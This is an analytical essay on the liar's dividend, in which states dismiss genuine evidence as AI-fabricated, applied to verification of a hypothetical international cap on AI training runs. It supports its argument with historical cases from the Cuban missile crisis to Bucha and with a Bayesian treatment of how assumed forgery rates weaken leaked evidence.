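# The liar's dividend and the dismissal of genuine AI compliance evidence

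## What is the liar's dividend, and where would it arise in an agreement on AI?

The liar's dividend is the benefit that a person or a state gets from calling genuine evidence fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. Suppose a newspaper publishes a real recording of a minister asking for a bribe. The minister, who has forged nothing himself, says that a computer made it, and some listeners believe him because they have heard computer-made voices before.

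The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), a *California Law Review* article on highly realistic digital forgeries of images, video and audio. They posted a first version in July 2018, soon after a Reddit user's tool for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos drew wide attention to the technique. Evidence about AI will often consist of written records, so "deep fakes" fits less well here than the broader term "synthetic media", which covers images, video, audio or documents that AI has generated or altered.

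Chesney and Citron discuss the liar's dividend last in the survey of harms in *Deep Fakes* and set it apart from the rest. It does its damage when people refuse to believe something true, rather than when they believe a fabrication such as a faked video of soldiers killing civilians. As the public learns that machines can fabricate recordings, people become more willing to doubt any recording, and an accused person can use that doubt to dismiss an authentic one as easily as a forgery. The benefit to liars therefore grows, in Chesney and Citron's words, "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes".

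Chesney and Citron expected two existing habits to strengthen the effect. Distrust of the press was already high, and people used the phrase "fake news" in place of argument. People also tend to accept claims that suit them, so a supporter of the accused would welcome a reason to ignore the tape. Chesney and Citron based this forecast on psychology and the politics of the time. Experiments can test whether audiences behave this way.

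Governments called documents forged long before AI, so the liar's dividend is only the extra credibility a false denial gains because people are now familiar with fakes. It is zero if nobody believes the denial, or if the audience would have believed it anyway. A state that truthfully calls a document forged earns no dividend, though it may use the same words as a liar. Agreeing to ignore claims of forgery would therefore not solve the problem, because innocent states would then be convicted on fabricated files.

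### The case of State B, and four other defences

In a hypothetical agreement, states cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Another party accuses State B of an undeclared run above the cap. The accuser offers three pieces of compliance evidence (records or observations that bear on whether a state is keeping the agreement): a satellite image of new cooling equipment at an undeclared site, a leaked log of computing jobs, and an internal memo that an employee passed on. The run took place and all three items are genuine, but State B says that AI made them.

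State B could have chosen other defences, and a government may use several at once, but only the claim that the evidence is forged benefits from the liar's dividend.

State B could also forge evidence, for example by doctoring a photograph to show bare ground where the cooling units stand. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron treat this as a separate and risky way of escaping the truth, though the risk is lower where there is no press and nobody else has the skill to expose the fraud. A forged photograph gives investigators something to examine, and another satellite may have passed over the same spot. If State B only says that the accuser's picture is AI-made, investigators have no new file to test.

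State B could accept that the evidence is authentic, meaning that each item is what the accuser says it is, and dispute only the conclusion. It might say that the cooling units are real but serve a weather-forecasting centre, and that the log is real but records an existing model answering users' questions. Honest governments will often need this defence, because data centres have many lawful uses.

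State B would concede more by blaming someone else. It would admit that a run over the cap happened on its territory, but say that a company renting the machines did it without the government's knowledge. The dispute would then be about who knew what, and how far a state is responsible for firms within its borders.

Finally, State B could accuse the accuser of hiding larger sites of its own, or of breaking the law by spying. Neither accusation casts doubt on the three items of evidence. But if State B says that the accuser's intelligence service fabricated the memo, it attacks both the accuser's motives and the memo's authenticity, and the attack on authenticity can earn it the liar's dividend.

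The weather centre excuse would have been as plausible in 1980 as it is now, but the claim that AI made the picture becomes more plausible as AI gets better at making pictures. The two defences also take different evidence to rebut. Proof that the memo came from a ministry's own computer rebuts the claim that AI wrote it, but not the claim that the ministry planned a run and then cancelled it. So when an accusation fails, it is worth checking which defence the audience accepted before blaming synthetic media.

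### What a real text would forbid, and who would judge

No agreement in force both limits AI development and provides for international verification. The closest match to State B's agreement is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such a system until it is safe to do so.

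Scher and colleagues would mainly limit the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models took more training than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

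Assuming one H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 operations takes a billion chip-seconds. A thousand chips would finish it in about twelve days, while sixteen would need about two years. If State B cheated, it would therefore have a reason to gather many chips in one place, and it would have to hide them along with their power and cooling.

Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a fixed cap would permit steadily more capable models. They therefore propose restricting some AI research too, and checking on it through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports.

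At declared sites, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, so the records would come from the agreement itself. At undeclared sites, the coalition would depend on evidence gathered from outside: supply-chain records, power consumption, open-source research, state intelligence and insiders who talk. All three items against State B were gathered from outside, so no inspector saw them being made.

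A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book from which Scher and colleagues begin their argument, describes in more detail how such material would be shared. Under *Article X*, each party would use its national technical means, such as satellites and intercepts, and a new agency would receive information from the parties and individual informants. The agency would have to protect state and commercial secrets, and could disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. These protections could make it harder to settle a dispute over authenticity, because the best proof that State B's memo is real may be the name of the employee who took it, which the agency has a duty to withhold.

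An Executive Council would then consider the information and either ask for more, propose an inspection at the suspected site, or drop the matter. The trigger for an inspection is "credible information", but *Article X* contains no test of credibility and no procedure for handling a claim that evidence is forged. It sets no penalty for falsely claiming forgery, although it forbids parties to deliberately hide things from one another's satellites and sensors.

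Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China as the only members of the council and add others later. An inspection under *Article X* needs a majority of the council, so both founders would have to agree to it. If State B were one of them, it could block an inspection with its own vote and publicly justify that vote by claiming the evidence was forged. Scher and colleagues also expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. State B's friends would therefore find it plausible that a rival's spies had concocted the file, even before anyone had examined it.

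State B's denial has at least two audiences. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron observe that the intelligence agencies of the most capable governments are well placed to judge a possible fake, and that a forger who wants an international incident does better to aim at the public. The same probably holds for a false denial. Analysts who work for the council's members might recognize it as false at once, while voters and third countries, who would never see the secret supporting material, might not. The MIRI proposal relies on sanctions and other international pressure, which need the cooperation of governments outside the council. Doubt among those governments could help State B a good deal even if every expert on the council knew the truth.

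### Where things stand at the end of 2026

Drafts of this kind have circulated for some years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. No such draft has come into force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed a staged approach starting with confidence-building and transparency.

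The talks between the United States and China in 2026 have at most reached that early stage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", as shown by the two texts reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over the superintelligence that the MIRI researchers want to prevent.

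In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had in mind warnings from each side about its own models. Such warnings accuse nobody of a breach, so the channel he described would not produce a case like State B's.

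Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is thin as a shared rule on AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency quoted Xi in more general terms, saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If one side accused the other of a breach, they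 would argue first about what the two presidents had promised, and only then about whether the evidence was authentic.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in a Chinese business publication, still described the session as planned for November and urged the two sides to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Whether the delegations met is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

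A cap on training runs would need a written limit, declarations of sites and chips, and foreign inspectors with a right of entry, which is much more than these talks have offered. According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

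## How have accused states dismissed real evidence as fake?

No government has yet had to answer an accusation like the one against State B, but several have responded to accusations about missiles, poison gas, nuclear research and killings by saying that the evidence was forged or staged. Six episodes, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to an American strike on a boat in 2025, can be compared by what the evidence was, what the accused state said about it, what settled its authenticity (if anything did) and how long that took.

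These six cases help show what has ended disputes about authenticity. They cannot show how often false denials work, because most became famous when the denial failed, and a false denial that everyone believed would now look like the truth.

### The photographs of Cuba, 1962

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council enlarged aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, was presiding over the Council. Zorin (1962), in *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin*, reported to Moscow the same day that he had ridiculed the pictures as "fabricated by American intelligence". When Stevenson pressed him on whether the Soviet Union was placing nuclear weapons in Cuba, Zorin referred to a statement of 11 September by the Soviet news agency TASS that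 the country had no need to base such weapons abroad.

Zorin's telegram was top secret and addressed to his own ministry, so he was not writing for a foreign audience. Either Moscow had not told him about the missiles, or he kept to the official line even in private. An envoy can deliver a false denial in good faith, so his apparent sincerity is poor evidence that the denial is true.

Zorin could also point to a real American deception. In April 1961 the CIA was preparing to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it bought surplus B-26 bombers for them, mainly because Fidel Castro's air force flew B-26s, and had the planes painted in Cuban colours. Stevenson then defended the cover story at the UN. Nobody had briefed him on the plan, according to the web page *Adlai Stevenson*, and the story was discredited within a day. Eighteen months later Zorin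 reminded the Council of it. His charge of forgery was false, but listeners had good reason to think Washington capable of faking evidence about Cuba.

Time's *United Nations* reported that Stevenson offered to direct a UN team to the sites to establish that the pictures were authentic, if the Soviet Union would ask Cuba to admit the team. Zorin did not take up the offer, and the Council never ruled on the photographs. Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) and Ghana proposed suspending the session so that talks could begin, and nobody objected.

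The denial lasted two more days. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) said that Soviet officers controlled the weapons and offered to remove "the means which you regard as offensive" if the United States removed its own missiles from Turkey. A day later, in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) wrote that "both you and we understand what kind of weapons these are" and told Kennedy that he had ordered his officers to dismantle them and ship them home.

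So the accused state settled the matter itself, while an American naval blockade was in force and both sides feared war. Neither letter mentions the photographs. Khrushchev changed his defence, admitting that the weapons existed but saying they were there to protect Cuba from invasion. In State B's case, this would be like dropping the claim that the satellite image is fake and saying that the cooling units serve a weather centre.

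### Iran and the "alleged studies", 2005 to 2015

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the closest precedent for State B's leaked memo. In 2005 the agency learned of a file that a member state had supplied. The IAEA (2011) described it as over a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. The file appeared to record work on "green salt" (a uranium compound produced as a step toward uranium metal or enrichment), tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's re-entry vehicle so that it could carry a new payload. The agency called the file the "alleged studies", which left open whether the studies had taken place.

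Between February and May 2008 the agency shared some of this material with Iran, which replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran accepted that some names of people, places and organisations were correct, but it focused on faults of form and format and rejected the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data. That September, ElBaradei (2008) told the agency's governors in his *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that Iran still considered all the documents fabricated or forged, and that the agency had made no substantive progress.

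Iran had a reasonable complaint about access. ElBaradei acknowledged in his May 2008 report that the agency held much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. According to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, argued in a letter to ElBaradei that the United States had handed over no originals because it had only forgeries. Without originals, nobody outside the supplying government could examine paper, ink or signatures. But a government protecting an informant inside Iran would also have withheld the originals, so their absence is only weak evidence of forgery.

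#### How the IAEA judged the file

In its public account of November 2011, the agency first assessed the file as a whole rather than declaring each document genuine. The material was technically complex, its parts referred to one another, and it covered research, development and testing over a period of time. It also included the working correspondence expected of a programme in daily operation.

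The agency then asked about the file's provenance, or documented history. Its staff met several times with the member state that had supplied the file, asked about that state's forensic work, and requested more information on the underlying sources.

The comparison with material from other sources mattered most. More than ten other member states had contributed information, including records of procurement, finance and foreign travel by people the agency linked to the work. The agency had collected some information itself, and Iran had provided some. According to the IAEA, all of this agreed on technical content, the people and organisations involved, and dates. The agency judged the information "overall, credible".

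A forger can produce one memo fairly easily, but it is much harder to produce a thousand pages that also match invoices and travel records held by governments whose files the forger has never seen. Checking a file against those records therefore gives good reason to believe that a programme existed, even if some page in the file is false, but much less reason to trust any particular page.

The case for authenticity also depends on the sources being independent of one another, which the agency asserted but outsiders could not check. Intelligence services share material, so a forged paper that passed through several of them could look like several confirmations. Iran's acceptance of some names is weaker support than it seems, since a competent forger would use real names.

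Another document in the same dispute had stronger corroboration. Iran admitted that a clandestine supply network had given it a 15-page text on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres, though it said it had not requested the text. When the agency asked, Pakistan confirmed that an identical document existed there. A forger trying to frame Iran would have had to control papers in both countries and would have needed Iran to admit receiving the text.

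#### What remains in dispute

Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) argues for forgery on the grounds that the documents bore no security markings or seals, and says this did not seem to concern the IAEA. The agency had been stricter in 2003 with the forged Niger uranium documents, which it exposed by comparing them with other correspondence. Iran also gave the agency evidence that someone outside the country had forged the handwritten notes on a May 2003 letter. Those notes supposedly tied a private contractor to the alleged studies.

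Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, has said that ElBaradei doubted one later document, a two-page plan in Farsi for a neutron initiator, the component that starts a nuclear chain reaction. It had no chain of custody (no record of who had held it since its collection), no identifiable source and no official markings, according to Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014). In 2009, ElBaradei resisted American and European pressure to publish a report on this and other documents, but his successor, Yukiya Amano, published one in November 2011. Both articles are by Gareth Porter, a journalist who has argued for years that Israel forged key parts of the file, so they represent one critic's view.

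Their objections vary in strength. The missing markings would suggest forgery if Iran's genuine internal papers always carried them, but outsiders would need authentic Iranian papers of the same type to know that, and Iran had little reason to supply them. The missing chain of custody for the initiator plan is a more serious problem, because when nobody can trace a document, its credibility depends entirely on the rest of the file.

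In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a "road-map" for closing the questions. Iran submitted written explanations, experts from both sides met, and inspectors visited particular sites. In December the IAEA concluded in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. According to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and the agency had no credible indications of it after 2009.

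Amano called the assessment "factual, technically sound and balanced" in the IAEA's announcement. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, was less satisfied. Its *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* noted that on most of the twelve issues the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence, because Iran had disclosed so little.

More than seven years after Iran's 117-page reply, the agency had a view of what Iran had done but had published no ruling on whether each disputed document was authentic. In 2018 Israel displayed an archive that it said its agents had taken from Tehran, but Iran called that a fabrication too, and people who suspect Israel of forging the first file have no reason to accept a second one from Israel. Inspectors later found uranium particles at undeclared Iranian sites. These are harder to dismiss, though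 they prove that nuclear material was present and don't prove that a memo is authentic.

### Khan Sheikhoun and Douma

On 4 April 2017 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than eighty people in Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. The first public evidence was video of the victims, filmed by medics and activists. About a week later, President Bashar al-Assad told the news agency AFP that the whole event was fabricated, and questioned whether the children in the videos were really dead. His ally Russia said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of poison gas, which contradicted Assad's account because it implied that the victims were real.

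Chemical tests settled the question. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, found sarin or traces of it in samples from the victims. Its staff could not safely reach the town, and Syria and Russia objected that other people had collected the samples. But material from the site that the Syrian government itself handed over also contained traces of sarin. On 26 October 2017, less than seven months after the attack, a joint panel of the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia rejected the finding, and in November it vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate.

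A similar argument began over Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, where gas cylinders hit residential buildings on 7 April 2018 and killed between 40 and 70 people. Early reports disagreed about whether the gas was chlorine, sarin or a mixture, and nobody had a mandate to name the culprit. Russian and Syrian officials and state media denied that a chemical attack had taken place and put out several incompatible theories. Later that month, Russia brought people from Douma to The Hague, where the OPCW is based, to say that a widely seen hospital video was misleading. The best short account is by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which includes Douma among three case studies of Russian disinformation about arms control.

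CSIS found that the denials had little effect at first, because the mainstream press dominated the discussion, but that they came to dominate it once the press moved on. It cites an Atlantic Council study covering 10–16 April, which found that Assad's supporters wrote six of the ten most-retweeted posts on Douma. Retweets show how widely a post spread, not whether people believed it, and CSIS acknowledges that it is hard to trace any change in policy to such a campaign.

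Meanwhile, Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, used photographs and videos on social media to build a timeline, locate the sites and estimate the number of dead. It tentatively concluded that a Mi-8 helicopter had dropped a cylinder, most likely of chlorine. The New York Times published a visual reconstruction on 24 June. The OPCW published its final report on 1 March 2019, almost eleven months after the attack. It found evidence of chlorine and none of nerve agents.

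#### The leaks

In October 2019 WikiLeaks began to publish internal papers from two dissenting inspectors. An engineering assessment that had already leaked argued that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. That would mean the scene was staged, as Russia had said.

An independent investigation then concluded, according to CSIS, that the two men had misrepresented their connection to the OPCW and the Douma team and had deliberately breached confidentiality. The OPCW stood by its report. The investigation's findings concerned the leakers' credibility and did not answer their engineering argument. The OPCW's attribution team answered it more fully in January 2023, almost five years after the attack, when it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected this finding too.

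The leaked OPCW papers were genuine. They recorded a real disagreement among staff, and supporters of the accused government used them to discredit a finding that later work upheld. Proof of authenticity would not have helped the OPCW, so detecting forgeries is not always enough to counter denial. A body that judges evidence about AI training runs will also have dissenting analysts, and some of their drafts may leak.

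Most governments did not wait for the laboratory results. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April 2018, the day the OPCW's fact-finding team arrived, according to CSIS. On 26–27 June, eight months before the final report on Douma, a special session of the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own team for naming those responsible. Russia, China and Syria voted against. The new team filled the gap left by Russia's veto, and it was created in a forum where no single state has a veto.

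Moscow went beyond public argument. Jaclyn Kerr, a researcher at the US National Defense University, points to an attempt by Russian military intelligence to hack the OPCW in 2018. In *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, she treats such operations as a complement to mass disinformation, with hacking used to attack the institution that must attribute blame and disinformation used to prepare the public to disbelieve it.

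### A missile that the public could not see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States began telling Moscow privately that a new cruise missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty. Washington briefed a NATO committee in early 2014 and made the accusation public that July. It kept its evidence secret because it came from national technical means, so Russia had no published photograph or document to call forged.

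According to CSIS, Russian officials first denied that the missile existed. In 2017, after the United States had released information about it, they acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. They also accused the United States of its own violations, citing its missile-defence system in Romania. They repeatedly argued that Russia must be in compliance because the United States had shown no proof.

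The United States gave a detailed public explanation only in November 2018, when its Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, briefed the press. He said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and to shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty permitted some long flights from fixed test launchers, so each kind of test might look legal on its own. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range. The public still had to take the American account of the tests on trust.

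NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach the following month, more than four years after the first public accusation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russian officials were still denying the breach in December 2022.

CSIS argues that the delay let Russia take the initiative. Russian officials could give plenty of detail while the Americans gave little, and the public found it hard to follow the question of what counts as a ground-launched missile. CSIS therefore recommends faster declassification, though it acknowledges that publishing intelligence can reveal how a state collected it. Washington had taken that risk in 1993, when it let the IAEA show satellite pictures of North Korean sites to the agency's board.

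This case is legally the closest of the six to an AI agreement. A treaty set a numerical limit, one party detected a breach with its own sensors, and the accused party called for proof that the accuser did not want to publish. The accuser's secrecy gave Russia much of the benefit that a liar's dividend would have.

In CSIS's remaining case study, Russia was the accuser. From October 2021 it alleged that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency did fund research there, but to improve safety and medical countermeasures. Russia took the charge to the UN Security Council and then to a formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention, which closed in September 2022 without a conclusion. The American denial was true, but many Americans didn't believe it, and CSIS thinks the agency's own fact sheets persuaded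 few people because the agency was itself accused. As in the missile dispute, outsiders saw an accused government say the charge was invented.

### The dead of Bucha

Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022. In early April, photographs and videos of dead civilians along one of its streets appeared. Russia's defence ministry responded on 3 April that Ukraine had staged the scene for the Western media, arguing that all Russian units had withdrawn by 30 March and the pictures had come out only days later.

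The New York Times checked that reason by comparing video of the street with satellite pictures from the American company Maxar. It found dark objects the size of bodies in the same positions by 11 March, when Russian troops held the town. The newspaper published the comparison on 4 April, a day after the ministry's statement.

A satellite picture at that resolution could refute the claim that someone had laid the bodies out after the Russians left, but it could not identify a killer. UN human rights investigators needed months to document individual killings in the town. Russia has kept to its story, so the rapid rebuttal persuaded only third parties.

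The rebuttal was possible because the ministry had given specific dates and a private company with no part in the accusation happened to have dated images of the same street. Other news organisations could obtain the same images, and nobody had to protect a secret source. Viewers may now be slower to accept such a rebuttal because fake satellite images circulated during the 2026 Iran war.

### The boat in the Caribbean

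On 2 September 2025, Donald Trump published a video of an American strike on a speedboat and said it had killed eleven members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, who were carrying drugs to the United States. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, reportedly replied that the video was very probably made with AI. He cited an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini and said the explosion looked like a cartoon. Reuters checked the clip with detection software and found no sign of manipulation, but said it was still checking.

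The Venezuelan government itself undermined the claim that the video was an animation. Little more than a week later, the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said that none of the dead had belonged to the gang and accused the United States of murder, an accusation that would make sense only if the strike had happened. Venezuela's legal argument was stronger than its argument that the video was fake, but the government could not use it while maintaining that the victims were animated.

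This case differs from the others because the United States had published the video to advertise its own strike, and had no motive to invent a killing for which it might later have to answer. Venezuela was embarrassed by the drug-running allegation, but even an authenticated video of the boat exploding could not prove what it was carrying.

### What generative AI adds

| Case | Evidence | Reply of the accused | What settled authenticity | Time taken |
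|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs | Forged by US intelligence | Khrushchev's offer to remove the missiles | 2 days |
| Iran, from 2005 | Over 1,000 pages of files | Forged | Nothing, for single documents; IAEA found the whole "overall, credible" | 3½ years from Iran's reply to that judgement |
| Khan Sheikhoun, 2017 | Video, medical and site samples | Fabricated (Syria); rebel gas store hit (Russia) | Laboratory analysis | Under 7 months to the panel's finding |
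| Douma, 2018 | Video, cylinders, samples | No attack, or staged | OPCW report; later attribution | 11 months; almost 5 years |
| 9M729, from 2013 | Secret intelligence | No such missile; then, range is legal | Nothing public; NATO accepted the US account | Over 4 years |
| Bucha, 2022 | Photographs and video | Staged after withdrawal | Dated commercial satellite images | 1 day |
| Boat strike, 2025 | Video | Probably AI-made | Venezuela's own accusation of murder | About 9 days |

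Only one of these denials mentioned AI. The others show that a government can call real evidence false without help from technology, and sometimes without a coherent story. Flat denial still works much the same way. The American journalism institute Poynter (2026) gives the example of a White House press secretary who told a reporter that Trump had not confused Greenland with Iceland, although video showed him doing so repeatedly.

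AI lets a state dismiss evidence as forged without saying who forged it. Zorin had to accuse American intelligence, Iran had to accuse the governments behind the file, and the claim that rescuers staged Douma required performers who would keep quiet. Each accusation invited questions about who had the motive, skill and opportunity. A minister who says that a computer made the video does not have to answer them. A state can also make this claim about evidence from a source with no government behind it, such as an employee who leaks a memo.

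Claiming that evidence is AI-generated also takes less work. Iran wrote 117 pages about form and format, while Ñáñez needed only a chatbot. His claim also contained no detail comparable to the Russian ministry's date of 30 March that an outsider could have used to refute it.

On the day he published the boat video, Trump said that footage of a bag dropping from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his own staff had already explained the incident as maintenance work. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn (2025) lists Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain among the places where governments or politicians have contested damaging recordings. She also notes that attempts to dismiss incriminating videos in this way have failed in American courts. Unlike the Security Council in 1962, those courts have a judge who controls the procedure and can make the parties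 answer.

Examples from 2026 show people doubting genuine pictures from the start, though none involves a treaty dispute. Poynter reports that journalists hesitated when Trump posted a photograph of the captured Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs, and that The New York Times found detection tools of little help. Maduro's appearance in a New York court soon afterwards confirmed that he was in custody. In the same month, the White House circulated a picture of an arrested protester that had been altered to add tears and darken her skin. The next government the United States accuses can truthfully cite that picture, like the painted bombers of 1961, as evidence that its accuser has used deception.

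AI has done less to help states dismiss physical evidence, because software cannot put sarin into a blood sample or ship missiles back from Cuba. States have dealt with such evidence in other ways. Kerr describes how the Soviet Union, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, disguised weapons work as medical research, invented explanations for outbreaks that its accidents had caused, and gave inspectors staged tours. Those methods took laboratories, officials and years of discipline, whereas State B can dispute the job log and memo with a press release because they are only files.

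State B may gain more from delay than from being believed. A forbidden run might need only twelve days, and the quickest ruling by an international body on who was responsible in these cases took more than six months. Only three of the denials met a decisive answer within days, and two of those answers came from the accused governments, in Moscow and Caracas. The third, over Bucha, depended on archived commercial satellite pictures of an open street, but a training run happens indoors. A denial that no expert believes could still delay a response until the run is over if the states with the power to act wait for an official finding, though three of them did not wait over Douma.

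## Does cheap fabrication make a false denial more believable?

Iran's nuclear file was hard to dismiss partly because a forger would have had to write a thousand consistent pages. Software can now write such pages quickly and cheaply. That should help a government that falsely calls a file forged, but how much it helps depends on the audience's usually unstated judgment of how likely such evidence is to turn up against an innocent state.

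### What a leaked memo is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a neutral government is assessing the memo that an employee of State B passed on. Before the memo appeared, the government put the chance that State B was cheating at 20%, which is its prior. It thinks that if a state is cheating, there is a 50% chance that a memo like this will leak. The forgery rate, f, is the probability it gives to a forged memo like this appearing if the state is innocent.

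In 1,000 cases like this one, the state is cheating in 200, and a real memo leaks in 100 of those. The state is innocent in the other 800, and if f is 1%, a forged memo appears in 8 of them. The government knows only that it is looking at one of the 108 cases with a memo. The state is cheating in 100 of those 108, so the memo should raise the government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to about 93%.

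If the government has instead read a lot about AI-written documents and puts f at 10%, forged memos turn up for 80 of the 800 innocent states. State B is then one of 180 states with a memo, 100 of them guilty, so the estimated chance that it is guilty rises only to about 56%. If f is 30%, the estimate is about 29%, and the memo adds little.

| Forgery rate the audience assumes | Real memos in 1,000 cases | Forged memos in 1,000 cases | Probability that State B is cheating |
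|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 30% | 100 | 240 | 29% |

For any other value of f, the answer is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8f). The 0.1 is the 20% prior times the 50% chance of a leak, and the 0.8 is the prior chance that State B is innocent.

State B is guilty and the memo is genuine in every row of the table. If AI moved the audience from 1% to 10%, State B's liar's dividend is the difference of 37 percentage points.

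The likelihood ratio gives a shorter way to do the sum. It is the chance of seeing the memo if State B is guilty divided by the chance of seeing it if State B is innocent. The ratio is 50 when f is 1%, 5 when f is 10%, and less than 2 when f is 30%. At a ratio of 1, the memo would not be evidence either way. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. When f is 1%, odds of 1 to 4 become 50 to 4, which is 93% again.

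The loss matters more for decisions that require more certainty. A government that will back an inspection once guilt is more likely than not can do so if it believes the forgery rate is below 12.5%. If it wants to be 90% sure before it imposes sanctions, it has to believe the rate is below about 1.4%. Moderate doubt could therefore rule out sanctions while leaving an inspection possible.

State B's denial is also more believable if the state is secretive. If real memos leak from its ministries only 5% of the time, a forgery rate of 1% is enough to hold the estimate at 56%, because the likelihood ratio is still 5. The denial also works better with allies. Suppose real memos leak 50% of the time. An ally whose prior was 5% would go to 72% on seeing the memo if it put the forgery rate at 1%, but only to 21% if it put the rate at 10%. A rival that began at 50%, and so needed little persuading,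 would go to 98% or 83%. The same rise in the forgery rate therefore lowers the ally's estimate by 51 or 52 points and the rival's by 15.

### The denial itself

State B now says the memo is a fake. A guilty government and an innocent one would both say that. If both are certain to deny it, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 56%.

Some guilty governments confess, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, so a denial should reassure people a little. Suppose one guilty state in ten would confess. Then 90 of the 100 states with a real memo against them deny it, as do all 80 innocent ones. A denial therefore lowers the estimated chance that a state is guilty from 56% (100 of 180) to 53% (90 of 170). This small drop occurs because some guilty states confess, so it would occur without AI too.

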